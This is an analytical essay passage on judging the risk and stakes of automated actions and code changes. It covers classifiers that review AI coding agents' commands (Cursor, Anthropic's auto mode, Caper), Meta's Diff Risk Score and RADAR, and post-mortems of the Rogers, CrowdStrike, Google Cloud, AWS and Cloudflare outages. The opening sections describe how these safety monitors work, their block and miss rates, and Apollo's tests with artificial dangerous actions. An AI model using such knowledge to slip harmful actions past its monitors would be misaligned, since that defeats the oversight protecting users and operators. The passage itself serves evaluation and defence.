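The text of a command like `make clean` doesn't reveal what it will delete, so one remedy is to give the model more to read. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project, so it can read script.py before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they give no miss rate. They also ran the same cases repeatedly and took a split verdict, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the instructions were unclear. An operator could also treat a split as a reason to ask a person.

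Anthropic has added context to auto mode too. The classifier is now given the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told before an upload whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on artificial dangerous actions. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's tests then fell from 12% to 7%.

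Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off, and writes a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

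To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked the safe twin in only 1.0% of cases, whereas checks that relied on text tended to block the dangerous command and its twin alike. On a broader set of 682 tasks the gap was smaller, 6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2%. (Auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results there don't describe Anthropic's product.)

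Giving the model the command's observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks, while giving it a prediction of those effects reduced only harm.

A trial run is only possible when the effects stay inside the copy. Caper can detect that a command tried to send something out, but it can't show what would have happened next, and a payment or an email to 40,000 customers can't be tried out harmlessly. The trial also shows only immediate effects. It might show that 614 files would disappear, but not that the warehouse needs one of them on Friday.

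For effects on other systems, prediction may be the only practical option. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the recorded results of code changes to predict which dependent programs a new change would break. They measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a forecast finds most of the real breakages and raises few false alarms. On invented software systems, the model scored 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a method that simply followed the recorded dependencies. That method was still better at predicting breakages along known links, but the model did better on links missing from the records.

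The model can also express uncertainty. Su and colleagues have it make several forecasts and count how often each dependent program appears among the breakages. If that share is $\beta$, the shop can either adapt the program in advance at a cost $c_{\text{adapt}}$, or leave it alone and risk a loss $c_{\text{damage}}$. Paying $c_{\text{check}}$ to find out first is worthwhile when

$$c_{\text{check}} + \beta\,c_{\text{adapt}} < \min(c_{\text{adapt}},\ \beta\,c_{\text{damage}})$$

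If a check costs 20 dollars, adapting the program costs 100 and a breakage costs 2,000, the shop should check whenever $\beta$ is between about 1% and 80%. Below about 1% it should do nothing, and above 80% it should adapt the program without checking. A list of dependents can only give a $\beta$ of 0 or 1, and the formula doesn't recommend a check at either value.

The loss figures must still come from another source, because the model predicts what will break but not how much loss will result. It is also much weaker on real software. For breakages through unrecorded links between real code libraries, its F1 was only 0.142, rising to 0.198 when the model could also read how each program used the code about to change.

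## How well do risk scores predict which code changes cause incidents?

Code changes are the main kind of action for which stakes ratings can be checked against outcomes. This is rarely possible for emails or payments, because nobody records what each one led to. A large software company stores every diff with its author, its text and the time it went live, and keeps a separate record of every incident. Once engineers have worked out which diffs caused which incidents, they can score the old diffs as if they were new and count how many of the harmful ones they would have flagged.

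*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) describes how experts at Meta review every incident and identify its trigger, whereas nearly all published research infers the responsible diff from the lines that a later fix changed. The experts may still blame the wrong diff when several go live within minutes of each other. Some incidents start with a hardware failure or a network outage rather than a code change. Code changes cause more of Meta's incidents than anything else, according to Meta's post about its risk score, but configuration changes are another large category.

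Researchers call this kind of scoring just-in-time defect prediction, because it happens when someone submits a change. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2012) explains that an immediate warning is practical because the programmer still remembers why they wrote the code as they did.

### What goes into Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta built its Diff Risk Score to loosen code freezes, which are bans on most code changes during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping weeks. At first, experts in each area listed the parts of the code they considered most important, and Meta held back any change that touched them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) tested this method on past changes. It would have held back 27.3% of all changes, including 38% of those that caused incidents. A model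 that rated files would have caught 56% of the incident-causing changes while holding back the same number of changes overall, and a model that rated whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

This comparison may be unfair to the experts. Their task was to name the most important code, which is closer to judging stakes than judging the probability of error, but the test gave every incident equal weight. If the experts caught fewer but larger incidents, they would still have scored lower.

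The version that Abreu and colleagues describe as in production used about a dozen inputs, which Meta's engineers had picked from nearly 100 candidates.

| Kind of input | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | Lines added and deleted, relative to the size of the file; whether the diff creates new files |
| Spread of the change | How many files it touches; how many people have edited those files |
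| Author's experience | How many diffs the author has landed; whether the author created the file |
| History | Whether the file, or its folder, has been involved in an earlier incident |
| The code itself | How complex the files are; which programming languages they use |
| Service criticality | Whether the file belongs to a service that Meta classes as highly critical |

A logistic regression turns these inputs into a probability:

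$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Each $x$ is an input and each $\beta$ is a weight learned from past diffs. A positive weight means that more of that input raises the score.

The regression doesn't use the text of the diff, so adding a comment to a file with a bad history raises the score, although a comment can't break anything. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried language models that are given the diff's title, the author's test plan and the changed code. They fine-tuned a model already trained on Meta's past diffs, using diffs labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The score is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the answer "1".

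Each model was tested on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, all newer than the diffs in the training data. Of these, 305 caused severe incidents.

| Diffs held back | Incidents caught by the regression | By the language model before tuning | By the language model after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

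Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would have caught the same percentage of incidents on average. At those levels, the tuned model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression. But before tuning, it predicted incidents less well than a dozen simple facts about the file and the author, so being able to read code helped little without examples of which code had caused incidents. The tuned model had a similar advantage in a second part of the company, where it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents at the 10% level and the local regression caught 26.3%.

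These results are out of date, since Meta has moved to newer models. The word "caught" is also too strong, because a programmer whose diff Meta holds back on a Friday can land it unchanged on Monday. The incident then still happens, but on a day when more people are around to deal with it.

### What a low base rate does to the flags

Suppose 10,000 changes include 10 that will cause an incident, and a score flags 10% of the changes and catches 60% of the incidents.

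| | Will cause an incident | Won't | Total | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 994 | 1,000 | 1 in 167 |
| Passed | 4 | 8,996 | 9,000 | 1 in 2,250 |

Flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as changes that passed, but only 6 in 1,000 flagged changes cause one.

Adams and colleagues give the figures of 10% and 60% as an example to explain what the Diff Risk Score is for, not as a measured result. In the 2023 measurements above, the tuned model caught only 42.3% of incidents when it flagged 10% of diffs, and the model that caught 60.8% had to hold back 27.3% of diffs. At the 42.3% rate, the flagged changes in the example would account for about four of the ten incidents. Meta's current score may well be better.

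A better model can only do so much about the false alarms, because

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{share of incidents caught}}{\text{share of changes flagged}}$$

In the example, 0.001 × 0.6 / 0.1, or 0.6%, of flagged changes cause incidents. Even a score that caught every incident would raise this only to 1%, because with 10 incidents to find, at least 990 of the 1,000 flagged changes are false alarms.

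Reviewing the flagged changes can still be worthwhile. If each review costs $50 and catches half of the faults present, reviewing all 1,000 flagged changes costs $50,000 and prevents three incidents. This saves money if the average incident costs more than about $17,000. Reviewing 1,000 random changes would prevent half an incident on average, so it would save money only if the average incident cost more than $100,000.

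The harder problem is keeping people reading carefully after hundreds of false alarms. Engineers at Meta wanted to know why the score had flagged their diffs, so Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried highlighting the blocks of code with the highest model attention. For diffs that had caused outages, the top two blocks included a line responsible for the outage 53.85% of the time and made up about a quarter of the changed lines. This is some help, but the test set was probably tiny, because most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/26. Engineers sent back 55 comments, of which 48 were negative. Some complained that the tool highlighted test files or boilerplate.

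The best experiment on flagging risky diffs measured whether their risk scores fell, not whether flagging led to fewer incidents. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%. In one group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and showed the diff's author a warning, which the author could bypass by giving a reason. The share of diffs that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

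This trial measured its outcome by the risk score itself. An author can lower a score by making the change safer, but perhaps also by writing a longer test plan. Counting incidents would be a better measure, but there may have been too few. Among the riskiest 5% of diffs in the 2023 data, just under 1% caused an incident. At that rate, two equal groups of 7,500 would have about 66 incidents each, and the extra reviewer would have to prevent about a third of the incidents in one group for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

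An author could also clear the warning by adding a plan for rolling the change back. Such a plan reduces the loss from an error without making the error less likely, so it is one of the few parts of this system that address stakes.

### Letting the safest changes through

A risk score can be very good at identifying changes that don't need review, even if most of the changes it flags are harmless. In the 2023 test, the half of the diffs with the lowest risk scores caused only about 35 of the 305 incidents, or one per 2,600 diffs. Meta relied on this when it relaxed its code freezes. Over one winter holiday period, it held back 16% of diffs, and Mockus and colleagues report that it landed 42% more diffs than the year before and had 52% fewer incidents. These differences also reflect anything else that changed at Meta between the two winters.

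RADAR, the system that Adams and colleagues describe, goes further by letting some diffs go live without human review. By their 2026 paper, it had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. How safe a diff must look to skip human review depends on where it came from.

| Source of the diff | Which diffs qualify | What else Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| A human author | The safest 5% | A suitable job and a place on an on-call rota |
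| Most AI tools and other bots | The safest 20% | Approval of the tool |
| An AI "runbook" (stored instructions for one kind of change) with a good record | The safest 50% | 60 days without an incident, few reverts and a daily limit |
| A codemod that applies a fixed rule | All | Approval of the rule itself |

These are defaults, and parts of the company can set their own. It makes sense that people face the strictest threshold, because a runbook repeats one narrow job, while a person's next diff could be anything. The runbook's history also solves a problem with one of the older inputs, the number of diffs an author has landed. That number is some indication of a human programmer's experience, but an AI agent may have landed thousands of diffs without retaining anything from them.

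Every diff except the codemods must also pass review by a language model. The model must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting, extra tests or the removal of unused code, and its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10. Code covered by US financial reporting law is excluded altogether.

Adams and colleagues report that diffs reviewed by RADAR caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs. They also say that diffs were not assigned to RADAR at random. RADAR gets the changes that look safest, and these would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

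The 2023 figures give a rough idea of how much selection could explain. The safer half of diffs then had 11.5% of the incidents and the riskier half had 88.5%, so simply sorting diffs by score produced a rate about one eighth as high, with no review of any kind. That leaves a factor of about six for everything else, including a better score, the excluded code, the runbooks' records and the language model's own filtering. Most of these are selection too. The ratio is therefore good evidence that Meta can identify a large set of very safe changes, and almost no evidence that automated review is better than human review at finding faults. (A footnote bears on this more directly. Experts went through all the incidents and, if its ambiguous wording means what it seems to, concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.)

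RADAR's diffs were also reverted less often, but only by a factor of three. If a revert is a rough sign that a change was wrong, then RADAR's diffs are wrong about a third as often as others, and each wrong one is about a seventeenth as likely to become an incident. That would mean RADAR selects for low stakes even more than for a low probability of error, as one would expect from a list of safe categories that includes comments and tests. Engineers also revert some diffs as a precaution, so the figure of one seventeenth is approximate.

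Meta has since relaxed RADAR's main threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't suffer, but they give only one incident rate, which combines the periods before and after the change. RADAR's diffs probably caused few incidents overall. If other diffs cause incidents at Meta's usual rate of about two in 1,000, RADAR's would have caused about 20, too few to tell much about the effect of relaxing the threshold partway through the rollout.

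### The same score at a different base rate

Amazon's Prime Video has the same problem as Meta, because it freezes changes during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) scored 149 commits that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't, using only the change itself and not its author or the file's history. In the main result, the score caught 83% of risky changes (its recall), with an F1 of 0.81.

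Both figures are averages over two datasets, and the second dataset consists of bugs in open-source projects. On Prime Video's commits alone, the best model had a recall of 0.788 and a precision of 0.926, where precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives about 0.85. The model flagged about 117 of the 149 risky commits and about 9 that were not risky.

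Kurup and colleagues calculated these scores on data in which 5% of commits were risky, which they say is about the share that lead to a recorded incident at Prime Video. At Meta the share was 0.17% in the 2023 test. If the Prime Video model caught risky changes and raised false alarms at the same rates on data with Meta's base rate, its precision would fall from 93% to about 29% and its F1 from 0.85 to about 0.42. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

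The open-source bug data show the same effect. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) describes a public counterpart to Meta's score, trained on commits of which 26% introduced a bug. About 49% of the commits it flagged had introduced one. By the same calculation, less than 1% of its flags would be correct at Meta's base rate.

Even a precision of 29% would be about 40 times what Meta's tuned model achieved when it flagged 10% of diffs. I doubt the gap is real. Kurup and colleagues drew their risky commits from the 40 packages with the most incidents on record. They also split their data at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from later commits before being tested on earlier ones. Commits behind the same incident may also have ended up in both the training and test sets. A plain logistic regression scored an F1 of only 0.145 on the same commits, surprisingly far below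 0.85. Prime Video hasn't yet used the model on live decisions. The next step is a trial in which the model scores new changes without affecting them, which should show whether the gap is real.

Kurup and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general language model from 2025, each commit's diff and description, along with six labelled examples, and asked it to judge the commit. It caught 78% of the risky commits, about as many as the specialised model, but only 16% of its flags were right. It would have flagged about 740 of the 2,980 commits, compared with about 127 for the specialised model. Newer models may do better, as Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor. But the task also differs from spotting an obviously dangerous command, such as one that deletes a database, because a diff that causes an incident has usually looked fine to its author and a reviewer.

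### Are small changes safe?

At Prime Video, the size of a code change was a poor guide to its risk. A model that used only measures of size, such as lines added and deleted, had an F1 of 0.565, while one that used only the structure and complexity of the code had an F1 of 0.809. Removing the size measures from the full model made no real difference. Size is probably still somewhat predictive, since older studies found that larger changes fail more often and Meta's regression includes it, but it adds little once a model includes measures of the code's complexity.

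Small changes matter because there are so many of them. In *The dominance of small code contributions*, Riehle looked at more than eight million open-source commits and found that the most common size was a single line, which accounted for over 12% of commits.

In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, an early version of their 2005 journal article, Purushothaman and Perry tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They used the records of a telephone switching system, where one subsystem of about two million lines had gone through nearly 32,000 requests for changes. They counted a change as an error if a later bug fix altered the same lines. By this measure, fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error.

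So the expert was wrong by a factor of more than ten, but 4% isn't negligible. Nearly 10% of the 72,258 changes affected one line, so up to about 290 one-line changes could have introduced an error. The method is approximate, because a later fix to the same line might correct a fault that was there before the change, and an error that nobody fixed doesn't count.

Purushothaman and Perry point out that programmers often skip inspections and tests for one-line changes because the risk seems small. But the online shop's migration had a far larger expected loss than a text correction, even though it was much less likely to be wrong. The number of lines in a change gives some indication of the probability of error but almost none of the loss. Purushothaman and Perry mention a one-character change that cost a company 1.6 billion dollars.

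### How large the incident will be

None of the scores in this section, including the Diff Risk Score, estimates how bad an incident would be. In training, a diff is labeled 1 if it led to a recorded incident and 0 if it didn't, so an incident that slowed one feature for an hour counts the same as one that took down the company's main product. The tests also count all incidents equally. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that measuring the impact of incidents would also be useful.

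The share of incidents that a score catches can differ greatly from the share of losses it catches. Suppose that nine of the ten incidents in the earlier example cost 10,000 dollars each and the tenth costs 5 million. A score that catches six incidents catches 60% of them, but the flagged changes account for about 99% of the total loss if the expensive incident is among the six and about 1% if it isn't.

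Risk scores partly reflect stakes, because an error becomes an incident only if it is serious enough for someone to record. The score therefore estimates the chance that the loss will exceed some minimum, which is probably part of why it is useful to include whether the code belongs to a critical service as an input. But the model is not trained to rank large losses over small ones once they exceed that minimum.

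Meta adjusts for stakes by date. Abreu and colleagues describe holding back the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends, when few engineers are available to fix anything, and the riskiest 50% in periods such as Black Friday, when an outage would affect far more people. This is sound, because when an incident would do ten times as much harm, a review is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability. However, the possible harm also differs between diffs on the same day, and Meta applies the same threshold to a change to an internal dashboard as to a change to the payment system.

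During the winter freeze, the number of incidents fell by 52% but the cost of handling them fell by only 47%, so each remaining incident cost about 10% more to handle, on average, than the year before. This is weak evidence that the score was slightly better at stopping small incidents than large ones. The difference could easily be chance, and the cost of handling an incident leaves out most of the harm to users.

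Meta could train a second model to predict the loss from an incident and multiply the two estimates, but it would have little data to train on. The 2023 models learned from 855,282 diffs, only 1,981 of which had caused an incident. A model of losses could learn only from those 1,981, and very few of them are likely to have caused large losses.

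## Why do minor-looking changes cause major outages?

Meta's incident records contain too few large losses for a model to learn from, but operators and regulators have published detailed reports on some of the largest outages elsewhere. Five of these outages, at Rogers, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud, AWS and Cloudflare, began with a change that looked routine or with no deliberate change at all. I chose only cases that ended in outages, and nobody publishes reports on routine changes that go well, so these cases can show how an estimate of the stakes goes wrong but not how often.

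### How Rogers came to rate its change as low risk

Rogers is a Canadian telecoms company whose mobile and fixed-line networks share one core, a set of central routers that carry traffic within the network and out to the internet. In 2022 it was upgrading this core in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, during the sixth phase, staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of the distribution routers, which sit between customers and the core.

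The filter controlled which routes (directions for reaching other networks) the distribution routers passed on. Without it, they sent the core a full list of internet routes, far more than it had the memory or processing power to handle. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, the core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 it could no longer process traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly 24 hours. Many couldn't reach the 9-1-1 emergency line.

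Rogers first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but rated later changes in the series as medium and the change that removed the filter as low. Xona Partners confirms that the rating fell because Rogers used an algorithm that took earlier successes into account, and the earlier phases had gone well. Because of the low rating, staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or give it any extra scrutiny. Xona Partners concludes that, by industry standards, such a change should have been rated high risk and tested in a laboratory first.

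### Why five successes proved so little

A run of successes is some evidence that the next phase will succeed too. Suppose a team is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of a serious error in each phase, or careless, with a 10% chance. Before the first phase, the chance of an error is 5.5%. After five phases without one, the team is more likely to be careful:

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{five successes}) = \frac{0.99^5}{0.99^5 + 0.90^5} \approx 0.62$$

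The chance of an error in the sixth phase is then 0.62 × 1% + 0.38 × 10%, or about 4.4%. Five successes have reduced that chance by only a fifth, which hardly justifies moving from the highest rating to the lowest.

Even a fifth is generous, because the calculation assumes all the phases are equally difficult. Rogers made different changes in different phases, so success with the others was little evidence of whether the core could keep working without this filter.

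The stakes were the same in every phase, because a mistake that brought down the core would have cut off the same 12 million customers. The algorithm lowered a single "risk" rating based on evidence about the probability of error, and that rating also determined how much checking the change received.

Less checking makes an error more likely to reach the live network. The earlier phases had higher ratings and were probably checked more, so their success was partly due to the checks. If the 5.5% and 4.4% in the example are the chances of an error that gets past laboratory testing, and testing catches four errors in five, then skipping testing would raise the chance in the sixth phase from 4.4% to about 22%. The phase with the lowest rating would be four times as likely to fail as the first.

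The same inference is safer for Meta's AI runbooks, whose past diffs resemble the next one.

Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners finds that the new version would have rated the change as high risk because the change belongs to a restricted type. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since Rogers designed the new algorithm with this outage in mind. Xona Partners also warns that Rogers will only learn how good the algorithm is by using it.

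### An undo that nobody could reach

The change at Rogers was hard to reverse, even though staff only had to put the filter back. They reached the routers through a management network that depended on the core, so the failure cut them off from the equipment they needed to repair, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Many staff also used Rogers phones, and about five hours into the outage the company was sending out competitors' SIM cards so that staff could talk to each other.

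Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Staff didn't have the error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they couldn't tell which one to reverse. They first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them.

Someone rating this change by reversibility could easily have put it in Waghmare and Sufi's R1, the class for changes that whoever made them can undo exactly. Restoring the settings would have been simple, but the change removed the access needed to do it.

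### Faults that wait for a trigger

Rogers could have prevented the outage by setting a limit on how many routes its core routers would accept. The missing limit was a dormant fault, a mistake that does no harm in a live system until some other event triggers it. While the filter was in place, the core never received enough routes for the missing limit to matter.

CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 came from a dormant fault in its Windows security program, called a sensor. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new way to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this new detection method listed 21 inputs, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first, because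 the detection rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look at it.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules "as part of regular operations", according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). One rule required a particular value for the 21st input, so sensors tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computers crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

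By then the fault had been in live use for about five months. It had gone undetected through CrowdStrike's release tests, a stress test and several real deployments because the tests, including all 12 automated test cases, and the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field. Passing many such checks therefore gave no evidence that this fault was absent.

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 was similar. It involved Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. Ventrata, whose online checkout had problems that day, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google had added a new quota check on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. No region failed during the release because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change,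 and no such change happened in that period.

Two weeks later, a new policy with blank fields entered the database. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

It is hard to say which of Google's two changes should have had the high rating, because the loss came from their combination. The code did no harm when Google released it, and the policy was a small piece of data that better code would have handled safely. This is also a problem for models like Meta's Diff Risk Score, which learn from incidents that experts have traced to a particular diff. The policy change may not have a diff to learn from, and experts who blame the code have to look back two weeks to find its diff.

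A trial period often misses a dormant fault. If the trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each day, a week-long trial will reveal the fault only about 7% of the time. Supplying the trigger deliberately is much more effective. CrowdStrike now tests every field with rules that require a particular value, which would have exposed the fault behind its 2024 outage before release.

Physical equipment can have dormant faults too. In October 2026, engineers at a Google data centre in Britain had disconnected one of its two main power feeds for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. The backup generators should have started automatically. But their controller sent no start signal, Google Cloud reports, because it measured the voltage on the far side of the open switch, where the disconnected feed was still live. Disconnecting the feed was ordinary maintenance and did no harm until the cable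 failed.

### When a change counts as data

Companies often check code more strictly than the data and settings that the code uses. CrowdStrike puts each new version of its sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, but it can send out new detection rules without changing the sensor. These rules are configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stresses, but they determined what the code tried to read, so bad data could crash a computer just as bad code could.

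Google also treated its two changes differently, releasing the code region by region while the policy data reached every region within seconds. Rating a change as minor because it is "only configuration" has the same weakness as rating `make clean` by its name, since neither label shows what the action will do.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a change to database permissions. Users already had indirect access to certain tables, and the change improved security by making this access explicit so that the company could control it more precisely (Cloudflare, 2025).

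One program used the database to build a file for detecting bots. Its query for a list of columns didn't specify which database to use, so after the change the results included duplicates. Cloudflare's traffic software allowed 200 entries in the file, more than three times the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

Cloudflare made the change at 11:05 UTC, and its timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare calls the outage its worst since 2019. An older version of the software, which some customers were using, didn't crash, but it gave all their traffic a bot score of zero, so those who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

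Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that anyone saw the permissions change as dangerous. To estimate its reach, someone would have had to trace its effects from the database to the program, then to the file, and then to the software on every machine. Listing what the permissions allowed would not have revealed those effects.

### Copying faster than anyone can react

Releasing a change gradually limits the harm only if its effects also spread gradually. Cloudflare was introducing the change to one part of its database at a time, but every five minutes the program built a new file and sent it to the whole network. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had supplied the data, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

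Suppose a faulty change spreads evenly and takes time $S$ to reach every machine, while people need time $D$ to notice and stop it. The share of machines that receive it is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{D}{S}\right)$$

At Google, the faulty policy spread in a few seconds ($S$) and the response took about 40 minutes ($D$), so the policy reached every region. If it had spread over 24 hours, a response within 40 minutes would have limited it to just under 3% of regions. The response would probably have been slower, because a small failure is harder to notice, but even a four-hour response would have limited it to about 17%.

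Fast copying has benefits, though. CrowdStrike has to keep up with new attacks and Cloudflare with new bots, and Google wants quotas to be the same everywhere. Slowing a security update leaves machines exposed for longer, as with the unpatched checkout page. Still, Google decided after its outage to copy such data in steps, even where the business wants it everywhere almost at once.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

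Estimating the length of an outage from the time needed to find and undo the mistake can give far too low a figure. At AWS, finding and undoing the mistake took less than a fifth of the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025.

The outage began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS has automated workers that keep its addresses up to date by applying a series of plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of these workers interfered with each other:

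1. One worker checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another worker applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed worker, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The other worker's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address in the region lost all its entries.

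This was another dormant fault, triggered by unlucky timing. AWS's account describes only routine automated updates, so a system that scores changes when people submit them would have had nothing to score.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but then the system that manages the physical servers on which customers start new virtual machines became overloaded. This system holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it has to keep renewing. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. The system tried to replace them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

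AWS calls this "congestive collapse". A more general term is metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its original cause has gone. In a simple version, a system processes $r$ requests a minute and each request expires after $T$ minutes. The system can clear a queue of $Q$ requests in time only if

$$Q < r \times T$$

Suppose a system can process 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 200 in two minutes. With a queue of 10,000, most requests expire before their turn. If programs resubmit them and the system also wastes time on the expired ones, the queue may never clear. Repairing the database that caused the backlog doesn't fix this, because the queue is still there.

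AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted parts of the system. By 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the DNS repair, the system had replaced all the leases, but a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines had built up. Some machines went into service before their settings arrived and failed health checks, which caused further trouble for the systems that distribute traffic. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

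| Outage | Time to fix the original fault | Time to main recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | About 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
| Cloudflare | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |

Google and Cloudflare had milder forms of the same problem. In one of Google's largest regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they shared. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes after the main repair. Rogers avoided a similar overload by reconnecting phones gradually, which it had learned to do in a 2021 outage.

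An estimate of the stakes should therefore include the time needed to recover after the change is reversed, which can depend on how quickly the reversal happens. AWS's leases expired gradually, so a repair within a few minutes would probably have left far fewer to replace. The second hour of an outage may do much more damage than the first, and multiplying an hourly loss by the time needed to reverse a change could greatly underestimate the total.

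### What is known about AI's part in Amazon's 2026 outages

None of the operators blamed an AI tool for the faulty change in their accounts of these five outages, but press reports linked outages at Amazon in 2026 to changes made with AI assistance.

Amazon described one incident as a user error that its systems let have too broad an impact. That is evidence that its controls were too weak, but it doesn't show what the AI contributed, because an engineer who follows bad advice from a coding agent has also made a user error. To determine the AI's part, we would need to know what the tool proposed, what the engineer changed and what any reviewer saw. Cloudflare published that sort of detail about its database query.

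Even clear evidence that AI had helped with a faulty change wouldn't show that AI makes failures more likely. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of outages will involve AI-assisted changes even if those changes are as reliable as the rest. A fair comparison needs the failure rates of both kinds of change, ideally for similar work.

### Which signs would have given a warning?

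The table shows whether each proxy would have indicated high stakes beforehand, based on a simple reading of the change immediately before the outage. For AWS, that change was the routine DNS update.

| Outage | Irreversibility | Reach | Money | Dependents | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | No, staff could put the filter back | Yes, the change affected what the core received | No | Yes, over 12 million customers | No, one filter |
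| CrowdStrike | No, the company could replace the file | Yes, millions of Windows computers | No | Yes, the organisations using them | No, two rules |
| Google Cloud | No, staff could correct the policy | Yes, every region within seconds | No | Yes, services worldwide | No, a few fields |
| AWS | No, a new plan normally replaces the old one | Yes, DynamoDB's regional address | No | Yes, many other AWS services | No, a routine update |
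| Cloudflare | No, staff could reverse the permissions | Only if someone traced the file | No | Only if someone traced the file | No, existing access made explicit |

These are my judgments, and they benefit from hindsight. The reach of the Rogers change seems obvious now, but Rogers rated the change as low risk at the time. The table also contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate a general miss rate or false alarm rate for any proxy. Money was no help as a proxy here because none of these changes was a payment, and it would have been no help at Knight Capital either, but it could still be useful for judging payments.

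The irreversibility column is the most surprising. In all five cases, the original setting or data looked easy to restore, but most of the harm came from downtime. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of putting every action that affects availability in R3 would have helped only if someone had recognised that the change could affect availability, which was the difficulty at Cloudflare.

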